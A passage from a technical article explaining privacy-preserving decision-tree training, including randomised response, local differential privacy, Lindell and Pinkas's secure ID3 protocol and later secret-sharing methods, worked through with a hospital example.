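Actual reports vary around these expected shares. The 750 patients who match E or Ē each choose at random, so the number who report E has a standard deviation of √(750 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 12.5. Dividing by 2θ − 1 = 0.4 raises this to about 31, which is the typical error in the collector's estimate of the 300 sick patients with A's first value.

### Growing the tree from disguised records

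Ordinary ID3 sends each record down one branch and then counts the records at the new node. Du and Zhan's collector can't do that, because a report that matches the path to a node may be the complement of a record that belongs at another node. For every node, the collector therefore goes back to all the reports. For a node with A=1 and B=0, it counts the reports that match this path and those that match the mirror path, A=0 and B=1, and solves the two equations for the size of the node. Adding the class to both conditions gives the class proportions at the node. Adding a candidate attribute gives the counts for the next split, from which the collector computes information gain as usual. If the class is not sensitive, people can report it undisguised, and the mirror condition then leaves the class unchanged.

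This recovers joint counts at any depth, whereas Agrawal and Srikant reconstructed one attribute at a time and so lost part of the relationship between attributes. But the error at a node also depends on the mirror path. If 10 patients belong to a node and 90 to its mirror image, the error at θ = 0.7 is √(100 × 0.21)/0.4 ≈ 11, which is more than the 10 patients at the node, so the estimate can be negative. Warner noticed that his own estimate could fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and thought this a remote possibility in large samples, but nodes deep in a tree have small samples.

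Pruning removes branches that don't help on fresh data. If those data are disguised too, a wrong prediction may be due to a bad tree or a false record. Du and Zhan run the tree on each disguised test record and on its complement, then apply the same two equations to the two accuracy scores. If the tree classifies 66% of the disguised records and 54% of their complements correctly at θ = 0.7, its accuracy on the true records is (0.7 × 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.54)/0.4 = 75%.

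### The test on census records

Du and Zhan tested the method on the first 10,000 records of the Adult census income data, which Liu, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham later used. The scheme needs binary values, so they split each attribute at the midpoint of its range. As a benchmark, they trained ordinary ID3 on the undisguised training records. They then disguised the training records, grew a tree and measured its accuracy on undisguised test records, repeating this 50 times for each of a dozen values of θ from 0.1 to 1.

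When θ was at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, average accuracy stayed close to the benchmark and varied little between runs. Nearer to 0.5, average accuracy was far from the benchmark and the results became erratic. At θ = 1 the tree was identical to the benchmark tree. It would also be identical at θ = 0, because everybody lies and the collector can reverse every report.

This pattern follows from the error formula. With 10,000 records, the error on a count can reach about 245 at θ = 0.6 and 2,500 at θ = 0.51. An error of 245 is small compared with the counts that decide the upper splits, but an error of 2,500 is large enough to overwhelm them.

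This result is weaker evidence of usefulness than it appears. Always predicting the lower income is about 76% accurate on the Adult data, and Du and Zhan's average accuracies all lay between 70% and 85%, so a tree could lose most of what it had learned and still score close to the benchmark. Reducing every attribute to two values also discards detail before any randomisation, and is especially crude for the eight attributes, such as occupation, that have no natural order.

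### The guarantee for a single answer

Du and Zhan described privacy only in general terms, as rising when θ moves towards one half. For a single yes-or-no answer, the definition of local differential privacy turns this into a number. A person whose true answer is yes reports yes with probability θ, and a person whose true answer is no reports yes with probability 1 − θ. For θ above one half, the ratio of the two is θ/(1 − θ), and the ratio for a report of no is the same. The smallest ε that satisfies the definition is therefore

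ε = ln(θ/(1 − θ))

At θ = 0.7, ε is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. *PLDP-FL*, a paper on training a shared model without collecting users' raw data, describes a version with coins. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A true "yes" is then reported as "yes" three times in four, and a true "no" is reported as "yes" once in four, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

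The table sets this ε beside the error that Du and Zhan's scheme leaves on the 300 patients.

| θ | ε for a single answer | Typical error on the count of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 136 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 684 |

### Privacy breaches

In 2003, before local differential privacy had that name, Evfimievski and colleagues reached an equivalent condition through work on randomisation. They started from a weakness in earlier schemes, which Gehrke illustrates with shopping baskets in *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*. Suppose 10 million people each have a basket of 10 items from a catalogue of 10,000, and 1% of the baskets contain three particular items. Each person keeps each item with probability 20% and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Replacing four items in five seems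 to give strong protection.

About 800 of the 100,000 people with all three items will still report all three. Someone who has only two of them can report all three only by keeping both and picking up the third by chance, which about 13 people do. Among the rest, fewer than 2 report all three. An observer who sees the three items in a randomised basket can thus be about 98% sure that they were in the true basket, up from 1% beforehand.

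Evfimievski and colleagues call this a privacy breach, and define it by two thresholds. An α-to-β breach occurs when a property of someone's data had a probability of at most α before the report and has at least β after it. Checking for breaches directly is impractical, because there are exponentially many properties and the answer depends on how the data are distributed. Their condition, amplification, concerns only the randomisation. For any two true values and any possible report, the report may be at most γ times as likely under one value as under the other. By Bayes' rule, seeing the report can then multiply the odds of any property by at most γ, so no α-to-β breach can occur if

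γ < β(1 − α) / (α(1 − β))

A rise from 5% to 50%, for example, takes the odds from 1 to 19 to even, so any γ below 19 rules it out. A rise from 1% to 98% requires a γ of at least 4,851, and no finite γ allows a rise from 50% to certainty. Course slides from UT Austin also cover the reverse case, in which a report makes a likely property seem unlikely, and the same limit on γ prevents it.

Setting γ = e^ε gives the definition of local differential privacy with δ = 0, so ε limits how much a response can change an observer's belief. For example, Warner's method at θ = 0.7 has γ = 7/3. An observer who thought a patient had a 5% chance of a disease can raise that estimate to at most 11% after seeing the patient's response, however well the observer knows the population.

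### Why the guarantee fails for whole records

Du and Zhan's scheme does not satisfy this condition. A report of 110 can come from a true 110 or a true 001, but never from 111, so the ratio of its probabilities under 110 and 111 is infinite and no finite ε applies. For a record with 20 binary attributes, a report narrows about a million possibilities to two. The value ε = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) describes only the protection between those two.

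In the hospital example, reversing both values never changes whether they match, so the collector learns for certain which 750 patients have matching values (A=1 and sick, or A=0 and healthy) and which 250 do not. This leak also lowers the error to 31. If each patient used Warner's method at θ = 0.7 to answer only "are you sick and in A's first group?", the error would be about 36, because the other 250 patients would add noise too.

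Narrowing a person's record to two possibilities may not hide much either. Zhan, Chang and Matwin, in *Privacy-Preserving Naive Bayesian Classification*, observed that anyone who knows whether a person told the truth about one attribute learns all the others. If one attribute is whether the patient is over 50, a collector who has met the patient can often tell whether that answer is true, and so work out the diagnosis. Sometimes the collector needs no outside knowledge. A woman who is not pregnant reports either her true record or its complement, which describes a pregnant man, so the collector can tell which one she sent and recover her whole record.

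Their remedy is to divide the attributes into groups and randomise each group independently, so that knowing one group does not expose another. With two groups, each report may come from four true records, and the collector solves four equations instead of two. The same three researchers, Zhan, Chang and Matwin, applied this to trees in *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Decision Tree Induction*, where three organisations hold different attributes of the same people. Each organisation disguises its own data, and one of them collects the results and grows the tree. On the Adult data and a set of breast cancer records, average accuracy over 100 repetitions fell as θ approached one half. Values inside a group still switch together, so the leak persists there unless each attribute has its own group, in which case the ε values of the groups add up.

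### What a guarantee for the whole report costs

A person can also treat the combination of all their values as a single answer. If there are k possible combinations, they send the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). This is generalised randomised response, and it satisfies local differential privacy for the whole report. A and the diagnosis have four possible combinations, so at ε = 0.85 each patient sends the true one with probability 0.4375 and each false one with probability 0.1875.

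The table compares the designs on the same count of 300. The factor is 7/3 throughout, except where the ε values add up.

| What each patient sends | ε for the whole report | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A and diagnosis, reversed together | No finite value | 31 |
| A and diagnosis, reversed independently | 1.69 | 53 |
| One of the four combinations of A and diagnosis | 0.85 | 54 |
| One of the eight combinations of A, B and diagnosis | 0.85 | 96 |

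A trusted curator could publish the same count with an error of one or two. In the local form, each further binary attribute nearly doubles the error, which would be about 178 with sixteen combinations and about 343 with thirty-two (four attributes and the diagnosis), more than the count itself. Even with eight combinations, the collector would often wrongly choose B for the root of the tree, because the Gini indices of A and B differ by 0.075 and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.13. However, each patient needs to report only once, because the collector can compute every node of the tree from the same reports without using more of the privacy budget.

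### Recent trees under local differential privacy

Newer methods keep the number of combinations small by deciding the shape of the tree without using the sensitive values. *Optimal Locally Private Nonparametric Classification with Public Data* (2023) does this by repeatedly halving each region of the attribute space along its longest side. It also assumes that some public records are available. Each person with a private record reports their leaf and class, with Laplace noise added to both. The collector uses these reports to estimate the class mix in each leaf, then takes a weighted average of this estimate and the one from the public records.

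Suppose an earlier public study had shown the hospital that A is the best split. Patients would then need to report only A and their diagnosis, which have four possible combinations. At ε = 0.85, the collector would label both leaves correctly about 99 times in 100, and the tree would then reach its full accuracy of 75%. That is a good result for a strong privacy guarantee, but it depends on the public study for the split.

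Laplace noise is a poor choice for such a small tree. Moving a person from one leaf to another can change the two reported lists by 4 in total, so each entry needs noise of scale 4/ε. The error on the 300 patients would be about 210, compared with 54 for generalised randomised response. The error of generalised randomised response grows with the number of leaves, though, while the Laplace error stays the same, and by this calculation Laplace noise becomes better at around 40 leaves.

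Another way to reduce the noise is to stop protecting attributes that are not secret. *Locally Private Estimation with Public Features* (2024) treats some of a person's attributes as public and randomises the rest along with the class. To choose a split, its algorithm considers cutting each of a region's longest sides at the midpoint, and compares these options using the public attributes and the randomised classes. A person's public attributes also rule out many leaves, so the randomisation has to cover only those that remain. If the patients' ages were public and only the diagnosis were private, plain randomised response at ε = 0.85 would estimate the 300 sick patients among the 400 older ones with an error of about 23. However, age would then have no protection, and anyone could use it to guess at the diagnosis, because three quarters of the older patients are sick.

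Some researchers train directly on the disguised records without first recovering the true counts. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) examined how this affects fairness, using random forests with default settings on six synthetic and four real data sets and averaging over 100 runs. In one of the synthetic sets, randomised response reversed the measured disparity between two groups, so a collector who looked only at the disguised data would be wrong about which group the model disadvantages.

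## Two parties build one tree without pooling their data: Lindell and Pinkas, 2000

Randomisation suits people who each submit their own data. Two hospitals that already hold true records can use the protocol Lindell and Pinkas published in 2000 to build one tree together without altering those records. The data are horizontally partitioned, meaning the hospitals record the same attributes for different patients. They agree openly on the attributes, the possible values and an upper limit on the number of records. Both receive the finished tree, which is identical or extremely close to the tree ID3 would build from the combined data.

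In the 1980s Yao had shown how two parties can privately compute any function by writing it as a circuit of logic gates and encrypting the circuit. Running all of ID3 this way would be far too slow, because the circuit needs every bit of every record as input, and each bit of one party's input requires at least one public-key operation, a slow kind of cryptographic calculation. A record with 15 attributes of ten possible values each and one of four classes takes up 62 bits, so a hospital holding half of a million such records would have to enter 31 million bits. That would take about a week at 50 operations a second, the speed Lindell and Pinkas assumed for a PC. A circuit also cannot branch, so it would need a copy of each later step for every possible outcome of the earlier ones. In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol, each hospital counts its own records, and the two use cryptography only to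 combine the counts.

Lindell and Pinkas assume that both hospitals are semi-honest, partly because no protocol can stop a party from lying about its input. A hospital that claimed to have no records would receive a tree built entirely from the other's patients. In their 2009 survey, Lindell and Pinkas argue that the assumption fits hospitals well because they broadly trust each other. It also covers a burglar who later breaks into one hospital's computer and reads the stored messages. Protocols against malicious parties came later and need more computation and communication.

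### Security by simulation

A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it receives during a run. A protocol is private if an algorithm that knows only the party's input and output can produce a fake view that nobody can tell from a real one. The party then learns nothing from the messages beyond its input and output, because it could have made them up itself.

In symbols, let x and y be the two inputs, f the function, r the first party's random choices and m₁, …, mₜ the messages it received, so that view₁(x, y) = (x, r, m₁, …, mₜ). The protocol privately computes f if there are efficient algorithms S₁ and S₂, called simulators, such that for all x and y

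S₁(x, f(x, y)) ≡ view₁(x, y)

S₂(y, f(x, y)) ≡ view₂(x, y)

The sign ≡ stands for computational indistinguishability, which means that no algorithm running in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the two sides apart, except with negligible probability. Kiltz, Leander and Malone-Lee note in *Secure Computation of the Mean and Related Statistics* that this short form of the definition is enough when f is deterministic, as it is here. If f involves random choices, the definition has to compare each view together with both parties' outputs.

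The addition of 180 and 120 from the first section passes this test. The first hospital kept 700, received 391 and then 233, and obtained a total of 300. A simulator given only 180 and 300 can draw random numbers for the hospital's own share and the first message it received. If it draws 700 and 391, it computes the last message as 300 − 700 − 391 = −791, which wraps to 233 modulo 1,024. The protocol is private even though the total reveals the other hospital's count, because the definition allows each party to learn whatever follows from its own input and the output.

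A protocol fails the test if the steps it takes depend on private data in a way that the output does not reveal. The 2009 survey gives the example of two parties who check whether their numbers are equal by comparing them digit by digit and stopping at the first difference. The output shows only that the numbers differ, but both parties also learn from the stopping point how many leading digits agree, which a simulator could not work out from one party's input and the output. Kiltz and colleagues found that several published protocols for computing a joint mean, none of which came with a proof of this kind, leaked information.

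### Turning the score into a sum

ID3 picks the attribute that leaves the least entropy in the classes after the split. Write T(a) for the number of records with value a, and T(a, c) for those that also belong to class c. Multiplying the remaining entropy by the number of records and switching to natural logarithms does not change which attribute wins, and it gives a simple score:

Score = Σₐ T(a) ln T(a) − Σₐ Σ_c T(a, c) ln T(a, c)

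For attribute A in the example, this is 400 ln 400 + 600 ln 600 − 300 ln 300 − 100 ln 100 − 150 ln 150 − 450 ln 450 ≈ 562.3. For B it is 641.9, so A is the better split.

Every term has the form x ln x, and every x is the sum of a count from each hospital, such as 300 = 180 + 120. Lindell and Pinkas therefore needed only one main building block, which takes v₁ from one hospital and v₂ from the other and gives each of them a random-looking share of (v₁ + v₂) ln(v₁ + v₂). Neither hospital sees a total such as 300. Once they have shares of all the terms, each can add and subtract its shares by itself.

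### The logarithm of a number neither hospital knows

Any x can be written as 2ⁿ(1 + ε), where 2ⁿ is the nearest power of two and ε lies between −1/4 and 1/2. For example, 300 = 2⁸ × 1.171875. Then ln x = n ln 2 + ln(1 + ε), and a Taylor series gives the second part:

ln(1 + ε) = ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3 − ε⁴/4 + …

For 300, the series converges quickly on the true value of 5.7038.

| Terms of the series | Estimate of ln 300 | Error |
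|---|---|---|
| None (8 ln 2 only) | 5.5452 | −0.1586 |
| 1 | 5.7171 | +0.0133 |
| 2 | 5.7023 | −0.0015 |
| 3 | 5.7040 | +0.0002 |
| 4 | 5.7038 | −0.00003 |

The two parts suit different tools. Finding the nearest power of two requires looking at the leading binary digits of x, which is easy with logic gates but awkward with arithmetic on shares. The series needs only additions and multiplications.

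For the power of two, the hospitals use Yao's method, the garbled circuit, on a very small circuit:

1. The first hospital writes the calculation as a circuit of gates. For each wire it picks two random keys, one that stands for 0 and one for 1.
2. For each gate it makes a table of encrypted entries. An AND gate has four, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry contains the key for the correct output, encrypted under the two keys for those inputs, so three entries hold the output wire's 0 key and one holds its 1 key. The hospital shuffles the entries.
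3. It sends the tables to the second hospital, along with the keys for its own input bits. The keys are random strings, so they do not show which bits they stand for.
4. The second hospital obtains the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, which the next paragraph explains.
5. The second hospital works through the circuit. With one key per input wire it can decrypt just one entry in each table, which gives it one key for the next wire but no hint whether that key means 0 or 1. Only the final wires come with a list that translates keys into bits.

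In an oblivious transfer, a sender has two strings and a receiver picks one. The receiver learns nothing about the other string, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver picked. A simple version uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The receiver sends two public keys, one for each string, but has the private key only for the string it wants. The sender encrypts each string with its key, and the receiver can decrypt only the one it picked. This version relies on a semi-honest receiver, since a dishonest one could keep both private keys. In the example, counts can go up to 1,000, so the second hospital's count of 120 takes ten bits and needs ten transfers, one for each bit.

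Inside the circuit, 180 and 120 add up to 300, or 100101100 in binary. The leading 1 is in the place for 256 and a 0 follows it, so n = 8. The rest of the protocol works with whole numbers, so the circuit scales its results by 2ᴺ, where N is a public number larger than any n that can occur. With 1,000 patients, N can be 11. Scaled this way, ε becomes 0.171875 × 2,048 = 352, and 8 ln 2 becomes about 11,357. The circuit splits these two numbers into shares, because outputting them directly would reveal x. The first hospital supplies two random numbers, α₁ and β₁, as its shares, and the second receives α₂ = 352 − α₁ and β₂ = 11,357 − β₁, modulo a large prime.

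The series comes next. The first hospital knows α₁ but not α₂, so it writes the series as a polynomial with an unknown z in place of α₂:

Q(z) = L · Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ (α₁ + z)ⁱ / (i · 2ᴺ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾) − w₁

Here i runs from 1 to k, the number of terms. Multiplying by L, the lowest common multiple of the numbers from 2 to k, clears the denominators i. The first hospital picks w₁ at random. If the second hospital could learn w₂ = Q(α₂), w₁ and w₂ would be shares of ln(1 + ε), scaled by L · 2ᴺ.

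It does so by oblivious polynomial evaluation, in which one party has a polynomial and the other has a number. The second party learns only the polynomial's value at that number, and the first learns nothing. The 2009 survey describes a version that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known constants, without decrypting them. The second hospital encrypts α₂, α₂² and so on up to α₂ᵏ under its own key and sends them to the first. The first multiplies each by the matching coefficient of Q, adds everything up and returns the encrypted total, which the second decrypts to get w₂. The first hospital sees only encrypted numbers, and the second sees only w₂, which w₁ makes random.

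Each hospital then multiplies its β share by L and adds it to its w share. The results, u₁ and u₂, are shares of L · 2ᴺ · ln 300. The factor L · 2ᴺ is the same for every logarithm, so it does not affect which attribute is chosen.

It remains to multiply ln x by x, when the hospitals have only shares of each:

(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁

The first hospital can compute u₁v₁ by itself, and the second can compute u₂v₂. For u₁v₂, the first hospital picks a random b₁, and the second obliviously evaluates the line u₁z − b₁ at its own count, z = 120. The second hospital receives 120u₁ − b₁, and this and b₁ add up to the product. The hospitals compute u₂v₁ the same way, and each adds its pieces to get its share of 300 ln 300 (about 1,711.1 before scaling).

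### Naming the best attribute

Choosing the attribute at the root of the example tree takes twelve runs of this protocol, six for each attribute. Each hospital then combines its shares into one share of each attribute's score. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the scores are 562 for A and 642 for B and the modulus is 10,000. The first hospital might hold 7,215 for A and 3,480 for B, and the second 3,347 and 7,162. A second garbled circuit adds each pair, subtracts 10,000 if the sum is 10,000 or more, and outputs the name of the attribute with the lower score. Both hospitals learn that A has the lower score, but not what the score is or how far it is below B's.

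Revealing the chosen attribute, A, is safe because the finished tree shows it. Once both hospitals know A, each can sort its own patients by their value of A and count them again for each branch without cryptography. This would not work with vertically partitioned data, where only one hospital knows each patient's value of A. Later protocols deal with that case.

### The order of the steps

At each node, the hospitals go through three steps:

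1. If no attributes remain, a small circuit adds the hospitals' counts for each class and outputs the most common class, which becomes the label of the leaf.
2. Otherwise, they check whether all the patients at the node belong to one class. Each hospital enters the class of its own patients, or a special symbol if they are mixed, and a private equality test compares the entries. If the entries show the same single class, the node becomes a leaf.
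3. Otherwise, they find the best attribute as above.

Lindell and Pinkas noticed that swapping steps 1 and 2 breaks the protocol's privacy, even though it produces the same tree and Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* presents ID3 in the swapped order. Suppose the hospitals have used up both attributes and reach a group in which the first hospital has 40 patients, all sick, and the second has one. The majority is sick whatever that one patient's diagnosis, so the first hospital learns nothing about it from the leaf. If the hospitals ran the equality test first, the first hospital would learn from the result whether that patient is sick.

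The test does no such harm while attributes remain, because the tree then shows the result anyway, with a leaf if the test succeeds and a split if it fails. From a leaf that forms before the attributes run out, each hospital can therefore infer that all the other's patients in that group have the same diagnosis. The protocol allows this because the tree ID3 produces would reveal it, but attacks on finished models exploit such leaks.

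The proof of security uses the same reasoning. The simulator goes through the finished tree node by node. At a split, it writes random numbers in place of all the shares, and the attribute's name as the output of the last circuit. At a leaf, it checks whether any attributes remain, which determines whether step 1 or step 2 produced the label. Lindell and Pinkas can treat each small protocol as if a trusted outsider ran it, because a composition theorem by Goldreich guarantees that the full protocol stays private when a private protocol replaces the outsider.

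### How close the tree is to ID3's

Because the series stops after k terms, the logarithms are slightly wrong, and the protocol may rank two attributes with almost equal scores in the wrong order. Lindell and Pinkas allow this when the attributes' remaining entropies differ by less than a tolerance of δ bits, arguing that the two trees would predict about equally well. If the difference is larger, the protocol must choose the better attribute.

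The required number of terms follows from the worst case, ε = 1/2, where the error of the logarithm is below 1/(2ᵏ(k + 1)). Each score adds up logarithms with weights that total at most twice the number of records, so it is enough that

1/(2ᵏ(k + 1)) < (δ/4) ln 2

For δ = 0.0001 this holds when k is above 12, however many records there are. In the example, the remaining entropy is 0.811 bits for A and 0.926 for B, so just four terms guarantee that A is chosen.

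The proof shows that the hospitals learn nothing beyond the approximate tree, but that tree could in principle reveal something that the exact one does not. Lindell and Pinkas reply that it reveals different information but, intuitively, no more. Kiltz and colleagues adopt a stricter standard, proposed by Feigenbaum and colleagues, under which someone who knows only the exact answer must be able to simulate the approximate one. The ID3 protocol is not guaranteed to meet this standard, since in a near tie the winner depends on counts that the exact tree does not show. Kiltz and colleagues meet it for the mean by adding random noise much larger than the approximation error. For a tree with a tolerance of 0.0001 bits, the leak is probably negligible, because it arises only when two attributes almost tie.

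### An error in the logarithm protocol

Eight years later, Ryger, Kardes and Wright implemented the logarithm protocol and reported in *On the Lindell-Pinkas Secure Computation of Logarithms* that the series does not work as written. The polynomial Q divides the i-th power of α₁ + α₂ by 2ᴺ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾. For most counts this division leaves a remainder, although Lindell and Pinkas assumed it never does.

The number 300 is one of them. Here α₁ + α₂ = 352, and with two terms of the series L is 2, so the scaled sum should be 2 × 352 − 352²/2,048 = 704 − 60.5 = 643.5. But in arithmetic modulo a prime p, dividing by 2,048 means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 2,048 modulo p, and the result is a whole number that need not be anywhere near 60.5. The sum becomes (p + 1,287)/2, an enormous number unrelated to the logarithm of 300, so the hospitals would end up comparing meaningless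 scores.

Scaling the series by L · 2ᴺᵏ instead of L · 2ᴺ corrects the error by removing the divisions. With two terms, the sum becomes 2 × 2,048 × 352 − 352² = 1,317,888. Dividing by the scale, 2 × 2,048², gives 0.1571, the correct two-term value. Kiltz and colleagues had already scaled a similar series this way to compute a reciprocal rather than a logarithm.

The much larger numbers should barely slow the protocol down, because Ryger and colleagues found that the prime hardly has to grow. Lindell and Pinkas had already made it large enough to hold the k-th power. With N = 11 and k = 13, it goes from about 169 bits to about 184, including the room needed for multiplying by x.

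Ryger and colleagues also question whether the logarithm needs to be so accurate. The records are a sample from a larger population, so a different sample could just as easily reverse a near tie. Their quick alternative uses a single garbled circuit. It takes the position of the leading binary digit as the whole part of the base-2 logarithm and the next four digits as the fraction. For 300 this gives 8.125 instead of 8.229, a larger error than the one sixteenth they quote. It still correctly chooses A over B in the example, scoring them at 800 and 1,009 bits (the exact scores are 811 and 926).

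### What it costs

Lindell and Pinkas estimated the computation and communication needed for a million records, 15 attributes with ten values each, four classes and ten terms of the series. Ten terms give a tolerance δ of about 0.0005. A node has 15 × 10 × 4 = 600 combinations of attribute value and class, and each needs a run of the x ln x protocol. The estimate leaves out the runs needed for the counts of the 150 attribute values on their own, but it is only meant to give the order of magnitude. Each run takes about 20 oblivious transfers, one for each binary digit of a million, so the node needs 12,000, which take four minutes at 50 a second. The messages total about 10 million bits times a small constant, which takes several seconds to send on a 1.5-megabit line.

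The number of records matters little, because it affects only the number of bits in each count. With a billion records, the 12,000 transfers would become 18,000, although each hospital would still have to count its own files. The number of nodes matters much more. The hospitals can process all the nodes on one level of the tree at once, which keeps the rounds of messages proportional to the depth, but they still have to do the computation for every node. At four minutes each, 1,000 nodes would take nearly three days.

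Ryger and colleagues measured about five seconds for one logarithm on 3.2 GHz processors. Almost all of that time went on the garbled circuit, which they ran on an early general-purpose system called Fairplay. The twelve logarithms at the root of the example would take about a minute, but a node with 600 would take 50 minutes if they were run one after another, far longer than Lindell and Pinkas estimated in 2000. Running the circuits between Yale and a college in New Jersey took about as long as running them on a local network. Ryger and colleagues thought the software could be made much faster.

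More efficient oblivious transfer has since removed much of the original overhead. The 2009 survey describes how two parties can carry out a small number of transfers with public-key operations, then produce practically unlimited further ones with fast hash functions. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, write that secure multi-party computation went from a theoretical curiosity in the 1980s to a tool for building real systems. Yet De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name high overhead, above all against malicious parties, as a reason few applications use it.

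## Secure training on numeric data and boosted trees, 2005 to 2026

The ID3 protocol of 2000 works for two semi-honest hospitals that hold records on different patients and describe them by attributes with a few possible values each. Many data sets do not fit this description, because an attribute such as blood pressure can take hundreds of values, or because a hospital and an insurer hold different facts about the same people (vertically partitioned data). More than two organisations may want to take part, and one of them may cheat. The hospitals may also want to keep the finished tree secret, which the protocol does not allow.

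Follow-up work in the 2000s made the protocol faster, but each version suited only one way of dividing the data, as Abspoel, Escudero and Volgushev (2021) point out in *Secure training of decision trees with continuous attributes*. They credit de Hoogh, Schoenmakers and colleagues with a general solution in 2014, in which the owners split every value into secret shares before training, so it no longer matters who held which value. In Abspoel and colleagues' own protocol, the owners send their shares to three servers, which do all the computation. Any number of owners can take part, and they can go offline once they have sent them. The servers also hold the finished tree as shares, so nobody sees it unless the servers agree to reveal it.

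The scheme splits every number into three pieces and gives each of three servers two of them. To share 300 modulo 1,024, an owner might choose the pieces 500, 700 and 124, which sum to 1,324, or 300 modulo 1,024. The first server gets 500 and 700, the second 700 and 124, and the third 124 and 500. No server can work out the number alone, but any two can, so the scheme assumes that at most one server is corrupt.

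In this scheme, the communication needed for a count does not grow with the number of patients. If each patient has a secret bit for A (1 for the first value) and another for the diagnosis (1 for sick), the count of 300 is the sum, over all 1,000 patients, of the product of the two bits. Each server can compute its part of every product from the pieces it holds. It adds up the 1,000 parts, adds a random mask that cancels against the other servers' masks, and sends a single number to one neighbour.

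### Every record in every node

Servers that see only shares cannot openly sort patients into branches, and even the size of a branch would reveal something about the data. They therefore keep all 1,000 patients at every node and give each one a secret membership bit, which is 1 if the patient belongs to the node and 0 otherwise. At the root every bit is 1. After choosing a split, the servers compute a secret test result u for each patient. A patient whose bit was v gets v·u in one branch and v·(1 − u) in the other. After the split on A, the first branch has 400 ones and 600 zeros, and the second has 600 ones and 400 zeros. The counts are correct because patients with a 0 add nothing to them.

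The servers do not learn that A won, either. They hold the winner as a shared vector, here (1, 0), and multiply it by each patient's values (a, b), which gives 1·a + 0·b = a. Stopping at a pure node would reveal that it is pure, so the servers grow every branch to a depth fixed in advance.

This makes deep trees slow to train. A tree of depth 10 has 1,023 inner nodes, and the servers go through all the records at each one, whereas ordinary training goes through each record about ten times in all. Hamada, Ikarashi and colleagues (2021) avoided these extra passes in *Efficient decision tree training with new data structure for secure multi-party computation* by keeping one list of patients for each level of the tree. After the split on A, the list might hold the 400 patients of the first group followed by the 600 of the second. A secret vector of flags marks where each group starts, with a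 1 at positions 1 and 401 and a 0 everywhere else. To compute a sum for each group, the servers calculate running totals down the whole list, which takes no communication, and use the flags to take differences between the totals at the group boundaries. For the next level, they sort the list by each patient's secret test result. The sort leaves patients with equal results in their existing order, so each new group stays together.

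The work now grows in proportion to the depth of the tree. With 10,000 records and ten numeric attributes, three servers needed 4.4 seconds for a tree of depth 5, 8.8 seconds for depth 10 and 41 seconds for depth 50. At depth 5, 100,000 records took 32 seconds. The servers learn only the size of the data and the maximum depth.

### Comparing splits without division

Lindell and Pinkas spent most of their effort on the logarithms needed for information gain. Later systems use the Gini index, which needs no logarithms. Abspoel and colleagues cite a finding that the choice between the two measures matters in only 2% of cases.

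The Gini index does contain divisions, which are slow on shares, but the servers can avoid them. Suppose a split sends L records one way and R the other, and the sick and healthy counts are L₁ and L₀ on one side and R₁ and R₀ on the other. Define

P = R(L₁² + L₀²) + L(R₁² + R₀²)

Q = L·R

With N records at the node, the weighted Gini index is 1 − P/(N·Q). Since N is the same for every split, the split with the largest P/Q has the lowest Gini index.

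| Split | P | Q | P/Q | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000,000 | 240,000 | 625 | 0.375 |
| B | 137,500,000 | 250,000 | 550 | 0.45 |

The servers compare the two fractions by multiplying each numerator by the other denominator. For A this gives 150,000,000 × 250,000 = 37.5 trillion, and for B it gives 137,500,000 × 240,000 = 33 trillion, so A wins. The calculation is exact and needs only additions, multiplications and one comparison, all on whole numbers. With more candidates, the servers compare the splits in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. They use the secret result b of each comparison to carry the winner forward as b·x + (1 − b)·y, without seeing whether it is x or y.

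A split that sends every record the same way has P = Q = 0 and could be chosen by mistake. Abspoel and colleagues therefore replace Q with αQ + 1, with α around 8, which gives such a split a score of zero and barely changes the scores of other splits.

More importantly, the products grow with the fifth power of the number of records. For 8,192 records they take about 60 bits, which limited Abspoel and colleagues to 8,192 records per tree in 64-bit arithmetic. For 100,000 records they can take about 80 bits. Hamada and colleagues ran their timings in arithmetic modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, so comparing products of that size exactly would require splitting them into pieces or using larger numbers, which might add to the 32 seconds.

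### Sorting numeric values in secret

Any value of a numeric attribute can serve as a cut point, and scoring a cut requires counting the records on each side of it. For example, with the ages 34, 20, 16, 25 and 60, the servers must compute that three people are younger than 34 and one is younger than 20. Comparing every pair of N records would give these counts but takes N² comparisons, or 67 million for 8,192 records. If the records are sorted, each record's position gives its count.

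Ordinary sorting algorithms choose each step based on earlier comparisons, so the sequence of steps would reveal the order of the data. Abspoel and colleagues use a sorting network, which compares and swaps the same pairs of positions in the same order for any data. The servers compute each comparison as a secret bit and use it to swap the two values or leave them in place. For N records, the number of comparisons grows as N(log₂ N)², which is about 1.4 million for 8,192 records, up to a constant factor.

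The servers sort each attribute once, before growing the tree. They keep the secret swaps and reapply them to the membership bits at every node. To speed this up, they combine the sorting order with a random secret order and reveal only the combination, which looks random. They can then replay the sort through a shorter network, which was about 3.6 times as fast for 2,048 records. They also rule out cuts between two patients with the same value.

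Abspoel and colleagues also built a version that resists a malicious server. The servers check the random numbers used in their multiplications, so they will almost certainly catch a server that cheats. As far as the researchers knew, it was the first protocol for training trees with this protection. The table gives the resources needed for 8,192 records with two numeric attributes.

| Step | Semi-honest | Malicious |
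|---|---|---|
| Sorting, once per tree | 30 s | 169 s |
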